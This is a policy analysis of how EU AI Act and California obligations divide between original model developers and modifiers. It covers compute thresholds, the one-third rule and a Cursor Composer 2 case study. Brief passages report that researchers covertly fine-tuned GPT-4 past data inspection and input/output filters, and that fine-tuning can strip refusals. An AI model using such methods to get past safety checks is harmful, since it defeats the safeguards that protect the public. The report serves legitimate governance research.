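# Who answers for a modified AI model: dividing frontier obligations between original developers and fine-tuners

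## How a model passes from its original developer to those who modify it

Users seldom get a large AI model straight from the people who trained it. One company trains the model on a very large body of text, code or images, at a cost few others can meet. Other companies, researchers and hobbyists then change it for their own purposes, and many products run on one of these changed versions. Lawmakers in the European Union and several US states have written duties for the most capable models, including safety testing, documentation, protection against theft and the reporting of serious incidents. These duties fall first on the original developer, the company or person that trained the model before anyone else changed it. Once a modifier (anyone else who changes the model) has altered it, somebody has to decide which duties pass to the modifier, which stay with the original developer, and who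 pays if the altered model does harm.

### From the first training run to a product

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes a chain of seven kinds of actor. Cloud companies and chip makers supply computing power, data providers supply training material, and model developers use both to train a model. Hubs such as Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish and download models, pass the model on to modifiers, whose products reach users directly or through an app store. One company can play several of these roles. OpenAI, for example, trains models and runs a store for applications that use them.

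In a hypothetical but typical case, Company A trains a language model in two stages. In a first large run, the model processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the training software repeatedly adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, so that it predicts the next token better. Company A then trains it on a much smaller set of examples so that it follows instructions and refuses some requests, such as those for help with chemical weapons. Up to this point, A can see all the data, the records of the run, the test results and the weights. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat all of this as part of the life of a single model, which begins with the large first run and includes any later work that A does on it.

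Company A, the original developer, publishes the model's weights. Company B, which sells software to hospitals, downloads them and fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on several thousand discharge letters. B can see its own data and test the fine-tuned model, but it knows only what A chose to publish about the original training. A may not know that B exists. B then adds standing instructions, a link to patient records and a user interface, and sells the product under its own logo as an assistant that drafts letters for doctors.

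Under the EU AI Act, A is the "provider" of the model, meaning the party that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. B will usually be the provider of a system, meaning the finished software that contains a model, and has the duties the Act attaches to that kind of system. Whether B's fine-tuning also makes it the provider of a model is an open question.

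B depends a good deal on what A tells it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of general-purpose models (models that can do many distinct tasks) must give companies like B enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. But the AI Act exempts providers of models under a free and open-source licence from that duty, unless the models belong to the most capable class. To qualify, A must publish the weights, the architecture and information on use, and it must still publish a summary of its training content. B can demand little else, even though modifiers like B have the most freedom to change the model.

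### Ways of changing a model

In the hospital case, B worked on its own copy of the weights, which gives it the most freedom to modify the model. B can train the model on any data, merge it with another one, or quantise it (store the weights with less precision so that the model runs on smaller machines). A's licence may forbid certain uses, but A has no technical means of monitoring what B does and cannot recall a copy once B has downloaded it.

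Many companies never publish their weights and instead offer fine-tuning as a hosted service. B uploads its examples, A's computers run the training, and B gets access to a version of the model that only B can use. Because A keeps the weights, it can inspect the examples, turn a customer away, or switch the tuned model off later. But customers can evade this oversight. Williams and colleagues describe an experiment in which Halawi and colleagues covertly fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4 through such a service until it acted on harmful instructions, and got past both the inspection of the training data and the filters on the model's inputs and outputs.

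It isn't obvious who the modifier is in hosted fine-tuning. B chose the data and wanted the change, while A ran the training and holds the resulting model. The European Commission leaves the matter to case-by-case assessment and notes in a footnote that control over the weights may be an important factor. On that reading, hosted fine-tuning could count as A modifying its own model, though the Commission doesn't say so.

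Other changes leave the weights alone. B can write better prompts, such as one telling the model to reason step by step before it answers. It can connect the model to a search engine or a database, or have the model produce twenty answers and submit the best. It can also write scaffolding, which is software that calls the model repeatedly and feeds its output back in so that it can carry out long tasks as an agent. Williams and colleagues count all of these as modifications because the effects can be large. They cite Davidson and colleagues, who estimated how much extra training compute a developer would have needed to get the same improvement on a benchmark. For most of the techniques in that study, some of which do change the weights, the estimate was more than five times the original amount, and for many it was more than twenty. The fine-tuning techniques typically cost less than 1% as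 much as the original training.

### How to estimate training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that went into training a model, and its unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation. For a standard ("dense") large language model there is a simple estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters (here, the weights), and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is roughly the number of operations the computer performs per parameter for each token. It uses about two, a multiplication and an addition, to make the model's prediction, and about four more to work out how each weight should change.

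The European Commission gives the example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. Multiplying six by the number of parameters and the number of tokens gives about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute. If a modifier then fine-tuned all of that model's weights on a billion tokens, the same formula would give about 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly one part in 3,300 of the original. The parameter count is the same in both calculations, so the compute ratio equals the ratio of the tokens.

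A developer can also calculate compute from hardware use by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. The Commission's example is an image model that took 200,000 chip-hours at an assumed peak of 300 trillion operations a second and 50% utilisation, which gives about 10^23 FLOP. The Commission accepts either method and allows an error of 30%.

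Adding up the computation used to develop a model is easy, but people disagree about what to include. For models in the EU's most capable class, the Commission wants a cumulative total that includes more than the operations that directly update the weights. If a developer privately uses a model to write 100 practice examples and trains on the best ten, the computation behind all 100 counts. Safety testing does not count, and neither does training a "parent" model whose outputs are used to teach a smaller one, a technique called distillation. A small model can therefore gain considerable ability from computation that is not included in its total.

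### Why laws use compute as a trigger

A compute threshold is a number of operations above which legal duties begin. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) make the case for such thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, and so, plausibly, more dangerous. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but can test for dangerous abilities only once a model exists. Outsiders such as cloud companies can check the compute figure without seeing trade secrets. Since compute costs money, a high threshold applies to companies that can afford to comply.

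The EU uses two such numbers. The European Commission considers a model to be a general-purpose AI model if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. The model's provider must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The 10^23 figure is only indicative, and is based on the compute typically used to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. The 3.8-billion-parameter model above falls just short of it, and a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even at 10^24 FLOP.

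The second number, 10^25 FLOP, is in the AI Act itself. The Act presumes that a model trained with more compute than this poses "systemic risk", and its provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. By the formula, a model with 100 billion parameters reaches this threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. California's 2025 law on frontier models, SB 53, sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP, and requires developers of models above it to publish safety information and report critical safety incidents.

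The Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy, and Erben and colleagues give three reasons why. Better algorithms keep producing more ability from the same compute. Newer models also gain much of their ability from lengthy computation before they answer, which training totals leave out. And developers now update their models so often that it is hard to tell a new model from a modified version of an old one. Erben and colleagues advise using thresholds to pick out the ten or twenty most advanced models, not to measure any fixed level of ability.

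A training-compute threshold may find original developers tolerably well but miss the modifiers who matter. A first training run is one large, expensive event, carried out by a company that keeps records. A modification can be cheap and still change a model a great deal, as Davidson's figures suggest, and a new prompt or scaffolding adds no training compute.

### How many modified models there are

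Hugging Face held 2.96 million public model repositories by August 2026, up from 2.43 million in January, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), which summarizes Hugging Face's own mid-year report. In early 2025, Williams and colleagues cited a figure of over 900,000 models.

Many of these are modified versions of other models. According to Constellation Research, the same report counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, and 82,506 of Google's models, for a total of about 234,000. Through the first seven months of 2026, 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives appeared each day.

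Counts of derivative models depend heavily on what qualifies as a derivative. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) cites a company statement claiming more than 300,000 Qwen derivatives. That is about twice Hugging Face's figure for the same month, and part of the gap may come from what each company counts. In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) put Qwen derivatives at more than 113,000, or over 200,000 if every model with a Qwen tag is included. OECD.AI's notes on its *Hugging Face* data also warn that double counting is possible because its method cannot identify which models derive from others.

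Most derivatives are also very minor. The AI Wire reports 28,531 conversions of Qwen models into GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers, and Alibaba's Qwen team published only 54 of them. Of all models on the site, 85.6% have been downloaded fewer than 200 times, while 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of downloads. Under a rule that treated every modifier alike, nearly all the effort would go to models that hardly anyone uses.

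At the other end of the scale, the modifiers are large companies. According to the same account, most American open releases above 100 billion parameters in 2026 build on Chinese models, so the original developer and the modifier are often under different governments. The site does not show fine-tuning done through hosted services or work that companies keep private.

### Why the duties are hard to divide

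Suppose B's assistant has lost some of its refusals after training on discharge letters and will now explain how to make a nerve agent. B may not have intended this. Williams and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data weakened a model's safety training.

One answer is to hold A responsible, because A knows the model best, has the most money, and could have built safeguards that were harder to undo. California's legislature took a similar approach in SB 1047, which would have kept the original developer responsible for lightly changed copies, but the governor vetoed the bill. However, A neither chose nor saw B's data, and with open weights could not have stopped the training. If A must answer for anything others do with its model, its safest course is to restrict modification or withhold the weights, which would prevent useful products like B's as well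 as harmful ones.

Holding B responsible puts the duty on the party that made the change and could have tested the result. The same duty would fall on everyone else in B's position, including students and two-person firms, many of whom lack the skill or money to test seriously for chemical-weapons knowledge. Those who fine-tune through a hosted service are further limited because they cannot inspect the weights. Williams and colleagues doubt that any single set of rules could fit such a varied group.

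If lawmakers make neither the original developer nor the modifier responsible for a modified model, the developer can meet every duty and a modifier can undo the result the next day without breaking any rule on models. It is uncertain how much harm has resulted from this gap so far. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable cases, and suggest that this is partly because it is difficult to prove that a modification, rather than the underlying model or its user, caused the damage. The case for acting therefore rests more on laboratory demonstrations than on a record of injuries.

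They recommend starting with the original developers, who should have to take foreseeable modifications into account, and adding narrow duties for modifiers who can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. This requires a way to identify those modifiers. The European Commission has chosen to measure the compute used for the modification, with a threshold of one third of the compute used to train the original model.

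## The EU's one-third rule for modifiers

The one-third figure comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), not from the AI Act itself. Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, notes that general-purpose models may be "modified or fine-tuned into new models", and a new model on the EU market must have a provider. But the Act sets no threshold for how much modification produces a new model. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's guide, describes this as a gap that the Commission has tried to fill. The Commission's guidelines appeared on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the duties for general-purpose models began to apply.

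The guidelines do not bind companies or courts, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. They still matter because the Commission alone enforces this part of the Act and has said it will base its enforcement on them.

### From a significant change to a third of the compute

The European Commission starts from the view that most modifications should not turn the modifier into a provider. It borrows from the Blue Guide, its handbook on EU product rules, under which a product can count as new after important changes to its original performance, purpose or type. Under its test for models, a modifier becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes any one of the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A modifier could therefore become a provider by making a model much better at writing software, even if the model can't do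 a wider range of tasks. Going by the wording of the test, making a model much more dangerous could also be enough.

It is hard to predict whether a change will be significant, so the Commission offers an indicator. A modifier counts as a provider if it used more than a third of the original model's training compute. Suppose Company A trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, which takes about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The threshold is then 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, or 5 trillion tokens if the modifier trains all the weights. Company B's few thousand discharge letters might come to 5 million tokens, a millionth of that threshold.

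Training on a given amount of data takes more compute on a large model than on a small one, so modifiers of large models would reach a fixed threshold with less data. The Commission therefore chose a threshold relative to the original model's training compute. A third of that compute corresponds to roughly a third of the original training tokens, whatever the model's size.

The one-third rule treats large and small models alike, but not models trained on different amounts of data. Two of the models in the Commission's annex took nearly the same compute to train, 1.3 × 10^23 and 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The first has 600 million parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, so a modifier could train it on almost 12 trillion more before becoming a provider. The second has 2.6 billion parameters and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens, so a modifier would become a provider after 3.3 trillion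 more. The Commission doesn't discuss this difference.

The European Commission places duties on modifiers who cross the one-third threshold because it expects a modification of that size to change the model enough that authorities and companies building on it would want to know. It also expects the modifier to have used enough new data to raise copyright questions. For models in the systemic-risk class, it adds that the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how so large a change will affect the risk, so the provider's own assessment can't have covered it. Presumably, an original provider can foresee the effects of smaller modifications and ought to plan for them, though the Commission doesn't say so.

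The guidelines don't explain why the threshold is a third rather than a tenth or a half. The Commission presents it as an expectation and cites no experiment to support it. Estimates by Davidson and colleagues suggest that a modifier can improve a model noticeably while staying far below the threshold, and OpenAI was concerned enough about low-compute modifications to test them before releasing the weights of gpt-oss. The Commission concedes that few modifications may currently meet the criterion, but calls the rule primarily forward-looking and says its approach may change. Cursor's Composer 2, a coding model whose modification took more compute than the original training, suggests that the criterion became relevant soon after the guidelines appeared.

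It is also unclear how strictly the one-third threshold applies. The guidelines treat it as an indication, subject to case-by-case assessment. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states more flatly that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they use more than a third of the original compute. The difference matters most for someone who uses very little compute to remove a model's refusals. Under the guidelines, the Commission could argue that this person significantly changed the systemic risk and so became a provider. But it would probably have trouble fining a company that had relied on the FAQ.

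### When the modifier does not know the original compute

Many developers do not publish how much compute they used. If a modifier can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, the European Commission substitutes a fixed number. For a model in the systemic-risk class, this is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22.

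The gap between the two tests can be wide, as these four invented originals show:

| Original model | Training compute (FLOP) | One third | Fallback | How much lower the fallback is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small general-purpose | 2 × 10^23 | 6.7 × 10^22 | 3.3 × 10^22 | 2 times |
| Large general-purpose | 5 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 | 50 times |
| Systemic risk, near the threshold | 2 × 10^25 | 6.7 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2 times |
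| Systemic risk, very large | 5 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 50 times |

Two companies could each use 10^25 FLOP to modify the model in the last row, and end up with identical models but different duties. If one company knows the original model's training compute, it has used 2% of that figure and has no duties as a model provider. If the other doesn't know the figure, it has used three times the fallback threshold and has the full set of duties for the most capable models.

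The fallback is strict because it uses the smallest amount of compute that would normally put a model in its class. It can be too lenient only for unusual models, such as one the Commission has designated as posing systemic risk even though its compute is below 10^25 FLOP.

A modifier can't simply claim not to know how much compute the original model took to train, because it can sometimes estimate the amount. It can count the parameters of an open-weight model, and if the developer has published the number of training tokens, the formula for dense language models gives a usable estimate. The fallback therefore matters most where the developer keeps the amount of training data secret. The developer has no clear duty to share the compute figure with modifiers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists computational resources among the things a provider must document for the authorities,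 but not among the things it must tell companies that build on the model. The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, can therefore obtain the figure, but the modifier may be unable to.

This gives the original developer some influence over its modifiers' legal position. By publishing one number, A can raise the threshold fiftyfold for everyone who builds on a very large model. If A prefers not to see large modifications, it can withhold the number.

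Even a known figure is approximate, because the Commission's 30% margin of error applies to both the estimate for the original training and the estimate for the modification. If both are off by the full margin in opposite directions, an estimated ratio of exactly one third could mean a true ratio as low as 18% or as high as 62%.

The European Commission also counts computation differently for the two classes of model. For ordinary models, it counts only the computation that directly contributes to updating the weights, rather than the wider cumulative total it wants for systemic-risk models. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many trial answers and the training software reinforces the better ones, so producing the answers can take up much of the computation. It is arguable whether that computation counts for an ordinary model, and a modifier near the one-third threshold would have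 to take a position.

### What the modifier owes, and what the original developer still owes

A modifier of an ordinary general-purpose model takes on duties when it crosses the one-third threshold, but under Recital 109 these should extend only to the modification. In the European Commission's reading, the modifier supplements the existing technical documentation with information about its changes, and its copyright policy and public summary of training content cover only the data it used itself. A modifier based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. The open-source exemption can remove the documentation and representative requirements, but not the copyright policy requirement.

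The original developer keeps all its obligations when another organisation modifies its model. *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a note by the law firm Slaughter and May, points out that both organisations may have to comply. The original developer remains the provider of the model it trained, and the modifier becomes the provider of the modified one.

The modifier's duties are much heavier if A's model already belongs to the systemic-risk class. The European Commission then presumes that the modified model also has capabilities on a par with the most advanced models, so the modifier takes on all the duties of that class, from testing to security. These are hard to meet for a company that never saw the original training data or test results.

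The modifier must also notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the criterion or learning that it will. Companies usually budget for compute in advance, so the deadline may fall before training ends. In the notification, the modifier estimates its compute to two significant figures and explains its method. According to the European Commission's web page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, providers must send notifications and incident reports through a secure system called EU SEND.

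A modifier can contest the classification, but it bears the burden of proof. It can argue that its model isn't among the most advanced. Since "most advanced" is judged against the field at the time of notification, someone modifying a model that led the field two years earlier has a reasonable case. The modifier cannot rely on its safeguards, because the European Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses risks and needs continuous attention. All the duties apply until the Commission accepts the modifier's argument.

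The heavier regime does not fit easily with recital 109, which limits a modifier's obligations to the modification and makes no exception for the most capable models. The Commission quotes the recital when it discusses documentation, copyright and training data, but not when it discusses systemic risk. Its FAQ repeats the limit without mentioning systemic-risk models. A practical argument for the Commission's view is that testing whether a modification would help someone build weapons requires testing the whole model. Recitals also explain a law and do not set rules themselves. Still, a modifier contesting a large fine would surely cite recital 109 in court.

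In one situation, the European Commission treats B as the model's provider regardless of how much compute B uses, even if B changes none of the weights. This happens when A supplies the model outside the EU and clearly excludes its distribution and use in the EU, but B builds it into a product for the EU market anyway. If B hasn't modified the model, recital 109 presumably wouldn't limit B's duties, because there is no modification to confine them to.

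### Further training by the original developer

The same training can have different legal effects depending on who does it. If a modifier spends 2 × 10^26 FLOP on a model that took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, it becomes the provider of a new model. If the original developer does the same training, the model is still legally the old one. This is because the European Commission treats all of a provider's training of a model as part of a single lifecycle, including training that others carry out for the provider, with no upper limit on compute.

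The Commission's reason is that developers work iteratively. They merge weights from several versions, compress them, use one version to train another and release updates along the way. It would be difficult to say where one model stopped and the next began. Having only one model relieves A of few obligations. It must keep the documentation up to date and, for a systemic-risk model, continue assessing the risks for as long as the model is in use. It must also track its total compute and notify the Commission if later training takes the model past 10^25 FLOP.

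The rule gives A more time to comply than it gives a modifier. Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the European Commission applies this deadline throughout a model's lifecycle. A can therefore keep training and updating an old model and still have until that date to comply. A modifier that passes the one-third threshold with the same model in 2026 has put a new model on the market and must comply at once. It may have to supplement technical documentation that A has not yet been required to write.

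It therefore matters who counts as having done the training, which is hardest to settle when B fine-tunes through A's hosted service. If control over the weights decides this, as the European Commission's footnote suggests it may, A is modifying its own model. No amount of hosted fine-tuning would then produce a new model or make B a model provider, and A's continuous risk assessment would have to cover the versions it tunes for customers. This would be sensible in some ways, because A can oversee the tuned model, while B cannot protect weights it does not hold and may not know how much compute the service used.

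But the Act's definition of a provider also covers anyone who *has a model developed* and markets it under their own name. If B chooses the data, pays for the training and sells the tuned model under its own brand, A arguably did the work on B's behalf. This is mostly theoretical for now, since customers of hosted services rarely use close to a third of the original compute. It would matter if a large company rented enough capacity to retrain a model thoroughly without receiving the weights.

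### Several modifiers in a row

The European Commission compares one modification with one original model. It does not address chains of successive modifications, although these are common on sites where anyone can download a modified model, change it again and upload the result.

Suppose three unconnected companies modify A's 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP model one after another, each using 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Each uses just under 32% of the original compute, which is below the one-third threshold, but together they use 6 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly as much as A did. Under the indicator, none of the three is a provider, and A is responsible only for its original model, which the final version may hardly resemble.

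The problem gets worse if "original model" means the version each company downloaded, including all the compute already used to make it. The third company's threshold would then be higher than the first's. Each modifier could add just under a third of the running total, and after three of them the model would have taken up to 2.4 times as much compute as A used. The guidelines fit better with measuring every modification against A's model, since modifiers below the threshold don't create a new model that could serve as an original, but even on that reading nobody adds up the modifications.

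The Commission has ways of dealing with deliberate splitting. If one company commissions all three rounds from contractors and markets the result, it has had the model developed and would most likely answer for the total. A company that modifies the same model twice, using 20% each time, would struggle to argue that these were separate modifications, though the guidelines don't address the case. Responsibility is less clear when the companies are independent. The Commission could apply the underlying test and argue that the third company's version differs significantly from A's original, but that company could reply that it made only a small part of the difference. The foresight argument does not help here either, because A could not foresee three modifications by strangers any better than a single large one.

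### A base model that passes 10^25 FLOP only after modification

The guidelines' passage on systemic risk deals with models that were classed as posing systemic risk before they were modified, but a modification can also bring a model into that class. Suppose a modifier uses 4 × 10^24 FLOP on A's model, which was trained with 6.3 × 10^24. The modifier is a provider because it used 63% of the original compute, and the combined total of 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP is above the 10^25 threshold for presuming systemic risk.

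Under the European Commission's annex on training compute, a developer who builds on pre-existing weights, for example by starting its training from them, should include the compute used to train those weights in its cumulative total. The modified model's total is therefore 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, so the Act presumes that it poses systemic risk, and the modifier must notify the Commission. The modifier bears the full duties even though A, which did most of the training, has only the ordinary ones.

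The harder case is a model just below the Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Suppose A used 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train its model and a modifier adds 2 × 10^24, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10^25, above the threshold. The modifier's compute is only 22% of the original, so by the one-third indicator it isn't a provider. A isn't responsible for the excess either, because the additional training was done neither by A nor on its behalf, so nobody has the systemic-risk duties for the modified model.

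For a single modifier, this can happen only if the original took between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. Below 7.5 × 10^24, any modification large enough to reach 10^25 is also larger than a third of the original. With several modifiers, the range is wider. In the chain described above, the second company takes the model past 10^25 FLOP using less than 32% of the original compute.

The Commission could argue that passing the Act's own threshold is by definition a significant change in systemic risk, whatever the ratio. This seems the better reading, because a non-binding indicator shouldn't override a presumption that the legislature wrote into the Act. The Commission can also place a model in the systemic-risk class by decision, based on more than compute. It says in its FAQ for the AI Act Service Desk that a model's autonomy or tool use can be decisive. Either way, the Commission would still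 have to establish that the modifier is the provider, because otherwise nobody would have to carry out the duties.

A modifier could also cross the threshold without knowing it. If it can't find out or estimate how much compute A used, it can use the fallback to determine whether it is a provider, but it can't calculate the cumulative total.

### What changed from the draft, and when

The Commission's draft, open for consultation from 22 April to 22 May 2025, was stricter. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, further training by the original provider would have created a distinct model if it used more than a third of the compute at which a model was presumed to be general-purpose. That third was about 3 × 10^21 FLOP at the time. *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*, a note by the Irish law firm Mason Hayes & Curran,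 gives the same figure for downstream modifiers.

Accounts differ on the draft threshold for modifiers. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), which compares the draft with the final text, describes the draft threshold as a third of the original model's compute and says that it stayed the same. But a relative threshold would vary by model, so the single figure of 3 × 10^21 makes sense only if the draft used a fixed one. Orrick states clearly that, in the final version, further training by the original provider never leads to a new model.

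If the draft's fixed threshold was 3 × 10^21 FLOP, it would have allowed A to fine-tune its 70-billion-parameter model on about 7 billion tokens. The final text allows 5 trillion, about 700 times as many. It keeps a similar fixed threshold as a fallback for modifiers who can't find out the original compute, but this is ten times higher than in the draft because the Commission also raised the general-purpose threshold. The Commission explained that the earlier general-purpose threshold was based partly on research models by universities and non-profits, which it considered unrepresentative.

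Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update from 30 July 2026, gives two dates for the guidelines on general-purpose AI: 18 July 2026 in its opening list and 28 April 2026 further down. Everything it describes, from the 10^23 threshold to the enforcement dates, is already in the text that the European Commission dates to 18 July 2025, so the 2026 dates don't establish that the guidelines were revised. The firm most likely got the year wrong in the first date.

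BioDiritto's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers of general-purpose AI* (2025), an entry in a University of Trento database, dates the guidelines to November 2025. There may be a better reason for this date, since in July the Commission only approved the content of a draft in English, and it later published the guidelines in all 24 official languages. BioDiritto's summary has the same one-third rule and fallbacks. Nothing in these accounts indicates that the rule for modifiers was revised.

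### Enforcement since August 2026

In 2026, the Commission published the AI Office's answers to questions from companies. *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, a summary by the digital-policy project CADE, says that when another company modifies or fine-tunes a model, duties may shift with the level of modification and with operational control over the resulting system. The mention of control recalls the footnote about hosted fine-tuning and suggests that the AI Office looks at more than the compute ratio. CADE reports no new threshold and no answer for chains of modifiers.

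Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, require a provider to reduce risks or withdraw the model from the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million, which is a large sum for a small firm that has misjudged whether it crossed the one-third threshold.

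According to CADE, the AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies since 2025, expects these to intensify after August 2026, and plans to use its formal powers when they are not enough. Companies that haven't signed the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models can expect more formal requests for information, because the AI Office knows less about how they work. Many modifiers that cross the one-third threshold probably won't have signed, since companies that see themselves as customers of model developers have had little reason to sign a code meant for developers.

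As of early October 2026, no information request to a modifier was publicly known. This is weak evidence about what the AI Office is doing, because the Commission keeps what it learns in such proceedings confidential and informal discussions leave no public record. But the one-third rule has no public precedent, so a modifier near the threshold has to rely on a non-binding text, an FAQ that states the rule more categorically, and its own estimate of the compute the original developer used.

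## Cursor's Composer 2: a modification larger than the original training

Anysphere, a San Francisco company usually called Cursor after its product, makes a program in which AI models help people write software. On 19 March 2026, Cursor released Composer 2, a coding model priced at a tenth of what Anthropic charged for Claude Opus 4.6. Cursor said it had trained an existing base model further, but did not say whose it was. The base was Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI had released in January.

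Accounts differ on who found this out. In a letter to Anysphere, the US House Committee on Homeland Security and House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) credit an independent developer who noticed a model identifier in Cursor's network traffic within hours of the launch. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits Kimi employees who examined the model. Cursor then confirmed the base model, and its co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss". Another employee, Lee Robinson, said only about a quarter of the training came from the base and Cursor had done the rest. His remark is the best public evidence that Cursor exceeded the EU's one-third threshold.

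### What Cursor did to the model

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026), published later that month, describes the model's training. Cursor first continued pretraining Kimi K2.5 on a large body of data, most of it code. It then updated all the weights through reinforcement learning on coding tasks in simulated Cursor sessions.

Composer 2's gains over Kimi K2.5 were large on two tests and uncertain on a third. On CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' work, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 and Composer 2 scored 61.3. On Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work, the score rose from 47.3 to 61.7. On SWE-bench Multilingual, another public test, Composer 2 scored 73.7. Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1 when Cursor ran that test and 73.0 according to Moonshot, so the gain may be close to nothing. The first two results point to a significant change in capabilities,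 which is the Commission's underlying criterion, though Cursor built one of the tests and ran its own model on both.

### Applying the one-third rule

If Moonshot supplied a quarter of the compute and Cursor three quarters, the modification took three times the original compute, which is nine times the threshold. Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May 2026. According to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*, it starts from the same Kimi K2.5 weights, and Cursor used 85% of the compute budget for its own further training. If the other 15% represents the base model's training, the modification took about 5.7 times the original compute.

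Both shares are Cursor's own unaudited figures, and the first is ambiguous. The Decoder reports the quarter as a share of the *pretraining*, which is hard to believe if taken literally. Moonshot had trained its model on about 30 trillion tokens, so Cursor would have had to add some 90 trillion more, mostly code. Robinson also counted fine-tuning in Cursor's part, so he was most likely comparing all the compute on each side.

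The result doesn't depend on precise figures. A modifier that uses exactly a third of the original compute contributes a quarter of the total, so Cursor would be at the threshold only if it had reported the two shares the wrong way round. Excluding the trial answers generated during reinforcement learning would lower the ratio to a third only if they accounted for eight ninths of Cursor's compute.

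### How much compute went into Kimi K2.5

Whether Composer 2 also belongs in the EU's systemic-risk class depends on the absolute amount of compute, which has to be estimated. Kimi K2.5 is a "mixture-of-experts" model. Its 1.04 trillion parameters are divided into many groups called experts, but it sends each token through only a few of them, so about 32 billion parameters are active at a time. The formula for dense models still gives a reasonable estimate if P is the number of active parameters. Using all 1.04 trillion would overstate the compute more than thirtyfold.

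Moonshot built K2.5 by training an earlier model, Kimi K2, on approximately 15 trillion more tokens of text and images, according to the announcement on its Kimi website. For K2 itself, Digital Applied (2026), a marketing blog, gives 15.5 trillion tokens. Both stages count, because they are Moonshot's work on the same weights:

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (30.5 × 10^12) ≈ 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP

NVIDIA puts the active parameters at 32.86 billion, which would raise the result to 6.0 × 10^24. Combining the lower estimate with Cursor's shares gives these totals:

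| | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (FLOP) | 5.9 × 10^24 | 5.9 × 10^24 |
| Base's share of the total | 25% | 15% |
| Cursor's own training (FLOP) | 1.8 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| Total (FLOP) | 2.3 × 10^25 | 3.9 × 10^25 |
| Cursor's training as a multiple of the base | 3 | 5.7 |

On these figures, the base model is below the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Both of Cursor's models are above it but below the 10^26 FLOP at which California's SB 53 begins to apply. Cursor's own training exceeds 10^25 FLOP in both cases, so both models pass that threshold whether or not the base model's compute is counted.

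The compute estimate for the base model, K2.5, is probably too low because it leaves out Moonshot's reinforcement learning and any computation used to produce synthetic training data. Both can count toward the EU's cumulative total, and together they would have to add about 70% to bring K2.5 to 10^25 FLOP. That would put Moonshot's model in the systemic-risk class but make little difference to Cursor, which would then be modifying a model already in that class.

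An overestimate would matter more to Cursor. With the base at a quarter of total compute, Composer 2 stays under 10^25 FLOP only if the base took less than 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, well under half the estimate. Cursor might have counted only the second of Moonshot's two stages as "the base". Its own training would then come to about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly one and a half times what Moonshot used in both stages, and the total would still be about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

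### Whether a coding model is general-purpose

The following classification is an independent reading of the Commission's criteria, not a decision by the AI Office or a position stated by Cursor.

Composer 2 generates text and took far more than 10^23 FLOP to train, so it easily meets the indicative test for a general-purpose model. But Cursor could claim that the model is too narrow to count, like one that only transcribes speech. Sanger's remarks to Bloomberg would support this claim. He said that Cursor had trained the model only on code and that it "won't help you do your taxes" or write poems.

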